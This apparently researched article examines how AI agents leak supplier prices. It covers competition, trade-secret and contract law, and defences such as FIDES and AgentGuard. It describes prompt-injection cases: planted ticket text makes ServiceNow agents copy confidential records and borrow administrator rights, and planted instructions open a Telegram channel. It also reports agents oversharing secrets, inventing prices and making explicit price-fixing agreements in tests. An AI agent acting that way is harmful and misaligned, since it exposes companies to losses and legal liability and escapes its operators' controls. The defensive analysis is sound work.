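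PRISM combines this with other signals, such as whether the text looks like a password or whether the agent has just used a tool, into a risk score between 0 and 1. It lets a token pass if the score is below 0.30, masks it if the score is between 0.30 and 0.60, and stops the output if the score is 0.60 or higher. PRISM can therefore interrupt an agent halfway through a key, before the rest enters the shared record.

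According to the paper, no tasks leaked with PRISM switched on, while 15% still leaked with the best alternative. The paper also reports that 89.3% of outputs passed unchanged, which is hard to believe. If 71.2% of outputs contain a secret without a defence, at most 28.8% can pass unchanged when none leaks. The paper also places 67.9% of outputs in the range where PRISM stops the text. Either PRISM interferes much more often than the paper claims, or the paper's figures describe different sets of runs.

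PRISM would probably do badly with prices. Its most heavily weighted signal looks for text formatted like an identifier or a key, and "€4.20" has neither the length nor the format. The model's certainty about the next token wouldn't distinguish a price from an order quantity or a delivery date, which the supplier needs, because the model would be just as certain when copying those. PRISM's backup check compares fragments of eight characters, which is longer than the price. And an agent that writes "a little over four euros" isn't copying a fixed string.

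### If the message stays inside the company

A purchasing manager might reply that none of this matters as long as the price stays inside the company. The furniture maker owns all of the agents, so a competitor learns nothing when one of them tells another what hinges cost.

AgentLeak offers some support for this view. Its two-agent teams leaked in fewer final outputs than single agents did, so a company that cares only about what outsiders see might prefer a team. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the coordinator received more structured instructions, which may have kept its answers shorter. El Yagoubi and colleagues also accept that most of the leaks they count are policy breaches, where an agent shares more than the task requires. They agree that an actual breach happens only when the data reach someone who shouldn't have them. They point to privacy laws that require companies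 to limit even internal use of personal data, but a hinge price is not usually personal data.

However, information in a message that looks internal often goes further. In another test with 100 scenarios per model, agents put sensitive facts into the data they sent to tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. If the tool belongs to another company, as a currency converter or freight calculator might, a price sent to it has left the company without appearing in any email. Sensitive facts appeared in the logs even more often, and an outside provider may store those logs.

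The team's final outputs leaked in more than a quarter of runs, nearly always alongside a leak in the internal messages. This doesn't prove that the agents producing the outputs got the facts from those messages, since a task that invites oversharing could cause both leaks. But an agent that has never received the price can't pass it on to a customer, and every unnecessary internal message that includes the price gives one more agent the chance to do so.

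The manager's argument also holds only if everyone in the company is allowed to know the price. Reid and colleagues give the example of an HR agent that has to work with IT and finance agents when a new employee joins. IT needs the employee's name and start date but should not know the salary. Similarly, the furniture maker may restrict Brandt's terms to the purchasing department, because a salesperson who knows them could take them to a rival along with the customer list. If the sales team's agent can read the shared record, anyone who asks that agent a question can in effect read it too.

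Some companies also have a division that competes with their own customers. Suppose Brandt makes cabinets as well as hinges. Its sales agent has the furniture maker's hinge order for the autumn, including the quantity, finish and delivery date. If that agent writes these details into a memory that the cabinet division's agent also reads, the cabinet division can learn a competitor's plans for the season even though no message has left Brandt.

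## When sharing supplier prices breaks the law

A company whose agent gives a supplier price to a competitor may break the law as well as lose money. Competition law limits what competitors may tell each other about prices, and the company that shared the information can be liable along with the one that received it. Sharing the price may also weaken the company's claim that it is a trade secret and breach the company's contract with the supplier.

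Suppose Hartmann and Lind, two chains of DIY shops, compete in the same towns in Germany and Austria. Their AI purchasing agents are arranging to share a lorry when Lind's agent asks where Hartmann gets its hinges. Hartmann's agent replies that Hartmann pays Brandt €4.20 with 60 days to pay, and will go no higher than €4.30 when the contract comes up for renewal in March. Nobody at either company reads the messages, and the next day Lind's agent asks Brandt for the same terms.

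### One-sided disclosure in EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Competitors can engage in a concerted practice without an agreement. They do so if they are in contact, the contact reduces their uncertainty about each other's plans, and they then act on what they learned. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) explain how this prohibition applies to exchanges of information. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they draw heavily on the courts' judgments.

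Under the guidelines, prices are generally commercially sensitive, and costs, quantities and customers may be too. The exchange can fall under Article 101 even though Lind's agent revealed nothing in return for Hartmann's price. A one-sided disclosure can be a concerted practice if the competitor requested or at least accepted the information and then acted on it. An authority may presume that the competitor acted on it, because a company that stays in the market probably takes account of what it has learned.

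Lind could have avoided this presumption by reporting the message to the authorities or by publicly distancing itself from it, for example by replying clearly that it did not want such information. The effect of the reply depends on how the other company understands it. A courteous agent is likely to thank the sender instead, and "Thanks, that's very helpful" is good evidence that Lind accepted the price information.

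Hartmann could also be liable, even though it is the victim of the leak. If Lind had firmly rejected the information, Hartmann's liability would have depended on whether an authority could still establish a concerted practice, so that refusal might have been Hartmann's best defence. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The agents exchanged only one message, but that is a weak defence because, under the guidelines, the nature of a contact matters more than its frequency. Even if Hartmann's agent had invented the price, as some agents did in Andon Labs' simulations, the exchange could still break the law, because a false price can influence a competitor. The age of the price matters more. In past cases, the Commission treated company data more than a year old as historical, though prices can stay sensitive for longer in a market with long contracts.

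### When buyers compare what they pay

Hartmann and Lind compete as sellers, and also as buyers of hinges. The guidelines say that buyers who negotiate separately must also decide separately what to pay. If they agree to exchange information about the prices they will pay, their sources of supply or the state of their negotiations, they may form a buyer cartel. A buyer cartel is a restriction "by object", so an authority doesn't have to show that it harmed anyone or that the buyers had a large market share. The guidelines give the example of five recycling companies that together buy 12% of used mobile phones. The companies agree on a maximum price and tell each other what sellers have offered them, which makes them a buyer cartel despite their small share.

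The €4.30 limit is therefore the most dangerous figure in Hartmann's message, because it reveals how Hartmann will behave in a future negotiation. But unlike the recyclers, Hartmann and Lind did not agree on a price. A lawyer for Hartmann could argue that answering a single question is not an agreement to exchange anything.

If an authority couldn't show a restriction by object, it would have to show a likely effect on competition. That would be difficult with hinges, because they are a tiny part of what a DIY chain spends and Lind could infer little from one price about what Hartmann charges for everything else. The same message about a shop's main product would be more serious. The guidelines describe a case where an effect would be easier to show, in which three companies with 80% of a concentrated market frequently exchange figures for a large part of their variable costs.

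### What a US court would have to find

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a US case needs some kind of agreement. If Hartmann's agent had volunteered its price and Lind had ignored it, there would be no agreement and no breach of Section 1. (The Federal Trade Commission has acted against unanswered invitations to fix prices under a different statute.)

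The agreement can be informal. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes asked one another for the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and answered because they expected the same in return. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to count as a combination, and that the exchange had broken the law by stabilising prices in a market where the companies made about 90% of shipments. An agent that tells a rival its price because it expects to need a similar favour later does much the same thing, though on a far smaller scale.

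The Supreme Court said in 1978 that exchanging prices isn't automatically illegal. Courts weigh the harm an exchange does to competition in its market against its benefits, a test called the rule of reason. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court applied this test to buyers, in this case employers buying labour. An employee had accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of sharing detailed salary data to hold down pay. The court considered whether sharing such data could affect pay in that market, and whether the data were recent, specific and confidential. It let the case continue without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

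Hartmann's message looks bad on the second question because it gives one company's current, confidential price. But a plaintiff would also have to show harm in a market, and sharing one hinge price is very unlikely to have caused enough harm. This requirement is the main difference from EU law, under which an authority that establishes a restriction by object doesn't have to show harm.

The legal risk is much greater if the two chains later raise their shelf prices together, because the message could then be evidence of a price-fixing agreement. Such agreements are illegal in the US whatever their effects, and making one can be a crime. Agents in the Vending-Bench Arena often made such agreements explicitly.

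US companies used to have clearer guidance on safe exchanges. In the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge a survey run by a third party if the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, no company supplied more than 25% of any figure, and nobody could identify an individual company's data. The agencies wrote this guidance for healthcare, but other industries relied on it too. They withdrew it in 2023, and withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of 2024. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) says new guidance on collaboration is expected. The withdrawal makes no difference to Hartmann's message, which met none of the survey conditions, but it matters to companies that want agents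 to compare prices through a shared service.

### Agri Stats and RealPage

Two recent US cases tested such services. Agri Stats collected prices, output and costs from meat processors' accounting systems and sent them back to the processors in detailed reports. According to the campaign group Economic Liberties, the participating companies sold more than 90% of the country's broiler chickens. The government challenged the exchange itself because of its effects. WilmerHale notes that this is rare, because enforcers usually present an exchange as evidence of another agreement, such as one to fix prices.

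The court refused to decide the case in Agri Stats' favour without a trial, but the parties announced a settlement in May 2026, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start, so the court never ruled on the allegations. The Justice Department says that Agri Stats must stop supplying sales reports and non-public prices, stop reporting costs for individual companies or plants, and offer most of its remaining data to meat buyers too. The court gave its final approval in September (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). Agri Stats denies the allegations, according to RFD-TV's *Firm to Farm*.

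The official in charge of the settlement called it a "significant red flag" when companies withhold information from the wider market but share it with their closest competitors. Hartmann's agent did this when it shared what Hartmann pays Brandt, which Hartmann would never show its customers.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. The government accused it of basing its recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords. A court approved a settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using non-public data from other landlords to calculate rents (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). Several states are still suing and have asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement ends their case (Law360, *States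 Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October, another court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million with renters, who had sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

These settlements show what enforcers object to and how much an exchange can cost. They don't establish that either exchange was illegal, so a court hearing a similar case would still start from decisions such as *Container* and *Todd*.

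Agents could recreate the RealPage problem without anyone planning it. *Agentic AI* (Suarez, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which five manufacturers each give the same AI agent their costs and ask it for the most profitable price. The agent could use all five sets of costs in its answers without the manufacturers knowing. If Hartmann and Lind rented their purchasing agents from the same provider and those agents shared a memory, Brandt's price could reach Lind without any message between the two chains.

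### Whether the agent's act is the company's act

Hartmann could be liable even if it never decided to tell Lind anything. The European Commission has rejected a similar defence for pricing algorithms. Its guidelines compare an algorithm to an employee or a consultant working under the company's direction or control, so the company is liable for what the algorithm does. EU courts have also long held companies responsible for the actions of people authorised to act for them, even when management didn't know about those actions. The same reasoning seems to extend easily to a program that writes emails about prices.

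A company's liability is less certain if an outside provider runs the agent with little supervision. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a consultant used one company's draft bid for a public contract to prepare the bids of two competitors. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company is liable for an independent contractor's collusion in three situations: the contractor was in fact working under its direction or control, the company knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. The third situation could apply to many companies that use agents. Agents in tests have given away secrets they had been told to protect, so a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a leak.

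Lind's knowledge is harder to establish. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies received a notice about limiting discounts through a booking system they all used. The Court of Justice held that sending the notice did not alone prove that each agency knew about it. Other evidence could justify presuming that they did, but an agency could rebut this, for instance by showing that it hadn't looked at the notice. Nobody at Lind looked at Hartmann's message either, but Lind's agent used it the next day. An authority would probably say that Lind cannot delegate its purchasing to an agent and then deny knowing what the agent reads. No EU court seems to have decided this question.

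US law has a similar gap. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that an organisation can be liable under antitrust law for people who appear to act with its authority. An AI agent isn't a person, but the standard summary of American agency law treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. Under either approach, the email counts as Hartmann's. But a conspiracy normally requires a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and it is unclear who, if anyone, made that commitment when two programs coordinated without their owners' knowledge. Suarez and colleagues expect difficult disputes over intent and agreement for this reason.

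As of late 2026, no competition authority appears to have ruled on a case in which one company's AI agent disclosed a supplier price to another's, but courts have started to deal with simpler cases. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger false information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a false statement to a customer under Canadian law, so it only weakly suggests how a competition court might treat a true statement to a rival.

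### Is the price still a trade secret?

Hartmann can rely on trade secret law to stop Lind from using the price only if it can show that the price was a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and EU Directive 2016/943 set similar conditions. The information must be secret, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A negotiated supply price can meet the first two conditions.

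An unrestricted agent makes the third condition, reasonable protection, harder to meet. Companies usually point to passwords, confidentiality agreements and rules limiting which employees may see a document. The law doesn't require perfect protection, so one leak doesn't prove these measures inadequate. However, an employee who reads Brandt's contract owes the company a duty of confidence and can be fired for breaking it, and neither of these restrains a program. If Hartmann let an agent read every contract and write to anyone, Lind's lawyers could argue that Hartmann had done little to protect any of the prices the agent could see, including those it never leaked.

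Hartmann could answer that it had told the agent to keep prices confidential. The strength of that defense may depend on the model, since some models in the group-chat tests almost always obeyed such a rule and others almost always broke it. A company that had tested its model and restricted its access would have a much stronger argument than one that relied only on an instruction. No court seems to have said yet what precautions count as reasonable for an agent.

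Under US law, an owner who discloses even a well-protected secret to someone with no duty to keep it confidential generally loses the right to protect it. Lind had no such duty. Hartmann's best response would be that the disclosure was a mistake. The US statute covers a recipient that uses a secret after learning it was disclosed by accident, provided the recipient learns this before materially changing its position. Hartmann should therefore write to Lind as soon as it discovers the message. If Lind has already signed a contract with Brandt, the notice may come too late.

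The case would be stronger if Lind's agent had obtained the price by deception, for example by claiming to work for Hartmann's finance department. The US statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, and the directive covers conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. Asking politely for the price probably doesn't fall under either provision.

A prompt letter would also help with competition law. Hartmann wants Lind to delete the price, and Lind wants proof that it refused the information. If Lind agrees in writing, deletes the figures from its agent's notes and drops its request to Brandt, both companies are in a better position than if they say nothing.

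### What Hartmann promised Brandt

Supply contracts often require the buyer to keep prices and terms confidential. Brandt's claim under such a clause would be the simplest of all, because it doesn't depend on the state of competition or on what anyone at Hartmann knew. In English and American law, a company that breaks a contractual promise is normally liable even if it wasn't careless, so Hartmann could not avoid liability by blaming its agent. Some other legal systems consider fault.

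Brandt would still have to prove its loss. Suppose Lind had been buying 50,000 hinges a year from Brandt at €4.60 and used the leaked price to get them for €4.20. Brandt would lose 40 cents a hinge, or €20,000 a year. If Lind had never been a customer and Brandt turned it away, Brandt might have no loss to claim. It could, however, refuse to renew Hartmann's discount, or end the contract if the terms allowed.

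Hartmann could also breach the clause without realizing it, simply by giving its AI agent the contract. Contracts commonly let a buyer share terms with its employees and professional advisers, but may not mention the company that hosts its AI agent. Hartmann can avoid a breach by getting Brandt's consent and requiring the hosting company to keep the contract confidential.

### How competitors can share information lawfully

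Sharing a lorry was a legitimate reason for the two agents to talk. The European Commission accepts exchanges of information, but only as far as a lawful form of cooperation requires them. The agents needed to compare addresses, delivery dates and load sizes, but not the prices of the goods. The guidelines describe a similar mistake by two manufacturers that swap part of their production to save on transport. They tell each other their costs, although they could have agreed on a price formula without doing so.

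If the chains want cheaper hinges, they can buy them together. Joint purchasing is generally lawful in the EU if the chains negotiate with Brandt as a group and Brandt knows it. A written agreement helps show this. The arrangement is unlikely to cause concern if the chains' combined share is no more than 15% in each of the markets where they buy and sell. They may exchange the prices and volumes needed for the joint purchase.

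Hartmann can also show Brandt's quote to another hinge supplier to get a better offer. The guidelines say that competition law doesn't stop a customer from doing this independently, though the confidentiality clause might.

Companies that pool their purchasing can limit what they learn about each other by setting up a separate body that collects each member's figures and passes none of them on. They can also use a "clean team", a small group of employees who handle the sensitive data, take no part in commercial decisions and follow strict confidentiality rules. An agent could do the clean team's work, but only if it shared no memory with the agents that negotiate for the company or set its shelf prices. A company would find it much harder to defend using one agent for both jobs and telling it to forget the other chain's volumes before it returned to its usual purchasing.

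## Access control: keeping prices out of an agent's reach

In 2025 the security researcher Aaron Costello got a group of AI agents to show an ordinary user a support ticket the user had no permission to read. He was testing Now Assist, a set of agents that the software company ServiceNow sells for office work such as sorting IT requests. His employer, the security company AppOmni, published his account.

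Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One reads and sorts support tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. He then created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it that it could finish its task only by copying the text of another ticket into this one, and that if it couldn't, it could look for an agent that could. When the administrator set the agents to work on the ticket, they followed the planted text and copied the other ticket's confidential description into it. The user owned the ticket, so he could read the copy. ServiceNow's protection against planted instructions was on throughout.

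In other tests, Costello got agents to email records to an outside address and to give a malicious user an administrator's rights. A supplier could try the same thing on the furniture maker's agent by sending an invoice query with instructions to look up the current hinge price and include it in the reply.

### Borrowing another agent's rights

Three default settings let ServiceNow's agents enlist one another: the underlying model supported doing so, agents published to the same place automatically joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to its teammates. The agents also ran with the rights of whoever had started the conversation, so when an administrator started one, text written by an ordinary user could take effect with the administrator's permissions.

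Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to do something that it has permission to do but they don't. Older software has the same weakness, but Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. In one variant, an agent that lacks a permission starts a second agent that has it.

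Limiting the agent to the one ticket it needed to sort would have stopped Costello. Checking the administrator's rights would not have, because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. Reid and colleagues recommend reducing an agent's authority each time it hands work to another, and checking it again before every sensitive action. In their example, a purchasing agent may spend $20,000 on servers. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 halfway through the negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

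ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company also emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI", but he thinks customers should have to switch the feature on themselves. That seems right, because many administrators don't know that their agents can recruit one another.

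Companies that use Now Assist can protect themselves by putting agents with different tasks in separate teams and by requiring a person to approve any action that changes records or sends email. Separate teams limit the damage but don't prevent the attack. Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would fix the problem, and acknowledged that it would undercut the automation customers are paying for. AppOmni (2025) sells software that monitors ServiceNow's agents for such attacks, so it benefits if customers are worried, but ServiceNow itself confirmed the behaviour.

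### Rules outside the model

If the furniture maker only instructs its agents to "never reveal supplier prices", a persuasive request can still get a model to reveal them, as happened in the group-chat tests. Software outside the model can block access to the prices however persuasive the request is. When an agent tries to open a contract, the software can first check a list of permissions and refuse access if the agent isn't on it. This protects only the data the software controls, so restricting the contract database doesn't stop agents from reading the hinge price in a shared-memory note.

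The simplest such system is role-based access control, which attaches permissions to jobs. The furniture maker might give its agents these roles:

| Role | Supplier contracts and prices | Spending limits | May write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Read | Set | Finance agent, negotiating agent |
| Negotiating agent | No access | Read | Suppliers, purchasing agent |
| Customer-service agent | No access | No access | Customers |

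The purchasing agent reads Brandt's contract and decides that the company should pay a new supplier at most €4.50 a hinge. It sends the negotiating agent a form with fields for the part, quantity, deadline and limit, but none for Brandt's price. Because the negotiating agent never receives Brandt's price, it can't reveal it to the new supplier. It could still reveal the €4.50 limit, which would cost the company money in that negotiation.

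Under this policy the negotiating agent can read every spending limit at any time and write to any supplier. Attribute-based access control allows finer rules, because each decision can depend on facts about the agent, the data, the recipient and the situation. One rule might let a negotiating agent read a part's spending limit only while it is negotiating for that part, and email only approved suppliers of that part. Another might send any order above €20,000 to a person. To enforce the first rule with roles alone, a company that buys 40 parts would need 40 negotiating roles, and would have to update them whenever a negotiation began or ended.

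### How AgentGuard checks an action

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribute-based system developed mainly at Fudan University. (AppOmni's monitoring product of the same name is unrelated.) Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent has read Brandt's contract and now tries to email someone outside the company.

To send an email, the model writes a request to the email tool with an address and a message. A small program between the agent and its tools, which takes about ten lines of code to add, intercepts the request and sends it to a central server along with the agent's identity, role and trust level. The server checks the request and these details against the company's rules, then allows the request, denies it or holds it for review. The program enforces the decision, and the server records which rule applied.

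The rules can also depend on what the agent did earlier in the session. For example, the furniture maker could block emails to outsiders once the agent has opened a supplier contract in that session. Reading a contract and writing to a supplier may each be harmless, so a system that judged them separately would allow both.

AgentGuard can also use a second language model to judge a request. This might catch a price written as "a little over four euros", which a rule that looks for digits would miss. But the decision then depends on a model's judgment again, and a message that manipulates the first model may also manipulate the second.

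Designers disagree about whether rules should consider the details of a request, such as the recipient's address. AgentGuard's rules can use these details, but *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), which presents a similar system called SEAgent, avoids such rules because a model fills in the details and an attacker may have manipulated the model. Rules that protect supplier prices should still check the address. An attacker may be able to change the address an agent writes to, but can't add it to the company's list of approved suppliers. The company should be more suspicious of details it can't check, such as an agent's statement that a message is "for the auditors".

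Luo and colleagues report no test results, so their paper doesn't show how many leaks AgentGuard would stop or how much ordinary work it would block. They also leave protecting multi-agent systems to future work. Ogundoyin and Ikram point out that AgentGuard controls what agents do with tools, but not which agents within a team may receive a value. The furniture maker could partly close this gap by routing all messages between its agents through a tool that AgentGuard checks.

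Simply granting or refusing access may also be too crude for business correspondence. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) proposes tailoring each answer to the requester's identity, relationship and circumstances. An agent might tell an auditor the exact price but tell a logistics partner only the size of the order. This is closer to how a good buyer behaves. But if a language model decides what to share, the company loses the main advantage of a rule enforced outside the model.

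### Labels that travel with the data

If an agent were banned from sending outside email after opening a contract, the purchasing agent couldn't confirm a delivery date. Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

Each piece of data carries a label that can list who may read it. Suppose the furniture maker labels two items:

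- Brandt's price: purchasing, finance, Brandt
- the delivery schedule: purchasing, warehouse, Brandt, the haulier

A message based on both items combines their labels, so only people on both lists may read it, in this case purchasing and Brandt. Before the agent sends the message, the software checks that every recipient is on both lists. The message can go to Brandt, but the software blocks it if the haulier is among the recipients.

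The software can't detect which parts of the context window a model used, so it treats all of them as used. If the price is in the window, the software applies the price's label even to an email to the haulier that says only "delivery on Tuesday", and blocks the email.

FIDES reduces this problem by storing restricted data separately and showing the model only a name, such as "contract_1". An agent that has to forward Brandt's contract to the finance department can ask the software to send "contract_1" there. The software checks the label and inserts the real text, so the agent can forward the contract without reading the price.

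Sometimes the agent needs to know something about the hidden data. A second model, which has no tools, can then read the data and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The company's policy may give this answer a looser label than the data it came from. For example, the negotiating agent could learn whether an offer is lower than the current price without learning the price. This is authorised release, and the company has to decide in advance which questions qualify. (Even permitted answers can reveal a price if an agent asks enough of them, a problem for the section on information minimisation.)

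FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and can block important actions that untrusted text may have influenced. With suitable labels, Costello's trick would fail both checks, because the planted description came from an untrusted source and the user who would see the copied text wasn't among its permitted readers.

Costa and colleagues note that a company could use the trust check without the reader check if it assumes that any disclosure made without untrusted influence is intentional. That assumption is unsafe for supplier prices because agents overshare during ordinary work, when every document they have read may be genuine and trusted.

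### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. Using GPT-4o, they compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, running both with and without the checks. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and the percentage of tasks completed in runs without attacks.

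| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack even without FIDES's method of hiding data, but that method lets the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on. Averaged over the four kinds of task, FIDES completed 50%, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same checks. The ordinary agent completed 84% without checks, so full protection lowered task completion by about 34 percentage points even with FIDES.

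A better model reduces this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 points, and it completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Some of GPT-4o's failures came from confusing the names of hidden items or looking up things it didn't need, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Other failures would remain with any model, because several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are designed to prevent.

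The zeros in the table are partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real company has no list of future attacks, and a single wrong label could let an attack through.

The results also provide little evidence about ordinary oversharing because, as Ogundoyin and Ikram observe, FIDES targets planted instructions. Its reader check should also work against an agent that overshares while trying to help, because the check depends on who will receive a message, whatever the agent's reason for sending it. But nobody has measured how often it would block a purchasing agent's legitimate emails. Costa and colleagues also left the fixed-form answers out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them, although a negotiating agent would need them constantly.

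FIDES guarantees only that restricted data doesn't pass directly into a message. Someone who watches the agent's actions may still infer something about that data, as a supplier can when a buyer rejects one offer and accepts the next.

### Agents that deal with several companies

An agent that negotiates with two suppliers at once has both of their offers in its context window. Reid and colleagues, in their August 2026 framework for agents that work across company boundaries, explain that this is risky because developers train most language models to talk to one user at a time. As a result, the models don't reliably keep track of who may know what.

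The framework contains no experiments of its own. Its main figure on this point comes from earlier research by Mireshghallah and colleagues, in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when instructed to protect it. The models probably dated from around 2023, so the rate may be much lower today. The framework also cites evidence that models withhold less information as conversations grow longer, so short tests may overstate an agent's safety in a negotiation that lasts weeks.

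The most direct remedy is to give every task, principal and counterparty a separate context. The furniture maker can run one copy of its negotiating agent for Brandt and another for the second hinge supplier, with no shared memory. Unlike a human buyer who has already spoken to Brandt, the second copy starts without knowing Brandt's offer. However, neither copy can play one offer off against the other, so the purchasing agent has to compare the offers and send each copy a new limit.

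Reid and colleagues also suggest two ways to let an agent work with data it can't see. The first uses placeholders, much as FIDES does. In the second, the agent writes a short program to process the data, and separate software runs it, tracks where each value came from and blocks any value bound for a forbidden recipient. A filter on outgoing messages can serve as a final check, though it works better on fixed fields than on prose, where a price can be written in many ways.

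Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a named person responsible for it, and shouldn't use an employee's login. The company can then give the agent fewer rights than any employee has. ServiceNow's default instead let agents act with all the rights of an administrator.

All these controls fail if the agent starts using a channel they don't cover. The security company Zenity Labs planted instructions that made an agent set up a new chat connection and answer messages from the attacker's Telegram bot. A competitor's agent might innocently suggest something similar ("it's easier if we continue in our shared workspace"), and the furniture maker's email checks wouldn't cover a price that its agent typed there. Reid and colleagues recommend a fixed list of services that an agent may connect to. The agent should treat a link from a counterparty as something to read, not as an instruction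 to follow.

Once a price has reached another company, the sender can't get it back. Brandt's software won't enforce the furniture maker's labels unless the two companies have agreed that it should. Under the framework, companies whose agents share an environment should therefore map in advance which data will cross between them and agree on how they will jointly respond to a leak. They should also agree on the meaning of terms such as "authorised", because such terms can refer to different permissions in different systems.

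### Broad labels, tired reviewers and negotiators who need the price

A cautious company may label its whole contract folder "purchasing only". The delivery address in Brandt's contract is then as secret as the price, and the agent can't give it to the haulier. The problem grows as the agent works, because each document it reads can remove more people from the list of permitted readers. By the afternoon, the agent may be unable to write to anyone outside the purchasing department. Staff will then be tempted to loosen the labels or switch off the checks.

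FIDES can label each field of a document separately, which avoids much of this, but somebody has to assign the labels. In SEAgent, a language model proposes labels for tools, agents and databases, and people verify them. That is practical for a few dozen tools, but for thousands of old contracts, a company might label only the fields that contain prices, discounts and payment terms, and accept that it will miss a price mentioned in a paragraph of text.

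Human approval takes time too. If an agent sends 300 messages a day, the checks hold back one in ten, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, that agent takes up an hour of the reviewer's day. Ten agents would take up ten hours, and long before that point the reviewer may start approving messages without reading them properly. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when the workload exceeds it. They also recommend adding known bad messages to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. A company could let routine messages through automatically and have reviewers check only those that mention money and go to a new recipient.

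Withholding a price is hardest when the negotiating agent would negotiate better if it knew that price. With a limit of €4.50, the agent may accept a new supplier's offer of €4.40, even though the company already pays Brandt €4.20. The purchasing agent could lower the limit to €4.20, but the limit would then equal Brandt's price, and the negotiating agent would reveal it by saying "I can't go above €4.20." Alternatively, the negotiating agent could submit each offer to the purchasing agent for approval, which prevents a bad deal but slows the negotiation.

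A permissions table also can't determine when it is wise to show Brandt's price to the new supplier. A purchasing manager can decide that and release the price for that one negotiation. If the label on the released price adds only the new supplier as a reader, the software will still stop the agent from repeating the price to anyone else.

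## Information minimisation: sending less

Information minimisation means giving each agent and recipient only what the task requires. Access control can stop a negotiating agent from reading Brandt's contract, but someone first has to decide what the agent needs. That is hard because what it needs changes from task to task, and sometimes from message to message.

Suppose a new supplier's agent asks how many hinges the furniture maker needs and what it pays for them now. The furniture maker can limit what the supplier learns in three ways. Before the conversation starts, it can put only selected facts in its agent's context window, such as the part number, quantity and delivery date. It can rewrite the agent's reply before sending it, so that "€4.20 from Brandt" becomes "a competitive price". Or it can withhold the price and tell the supplier only whether its offer is low enough.

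### Choosing what the agent sees

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two language models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's task and data and selects the facts the task needs. The second talks to the outsider and sees only those facts. The minimiser selects them before the outsider has written anything, so the outsider can't influence the selection. If the outsider later claims that the situation has changed, only the user can approve a wider selection.

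The design protects against outsiders who invent a situation in which sharing would be appropriate. In one example, the outsider describes an alien invasion and asks for the user's data to save the Earth. An agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of private data before a single question of this kind and 45% after it. With the minimiser, the agent protected 97%.

The test allowed only one question per conversation, and the user's data came as labelled entries, such as "dietary restrictions: peanut allergy". A company's records are messier. An email from Brandt may give the delivery date and the price in the same sentence, so a minimiser that can only pass on or withhold whole emails must either reveal the price or withhold the date.

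### Less detail and a fixed format

A filter can also pass on a less detailed version of a fact. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues describe a filter that turns a home address into "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age into "adult". The filter sits between the user's data and the agent and never receives the outsider's messages, so those messages can't influence what it releases.

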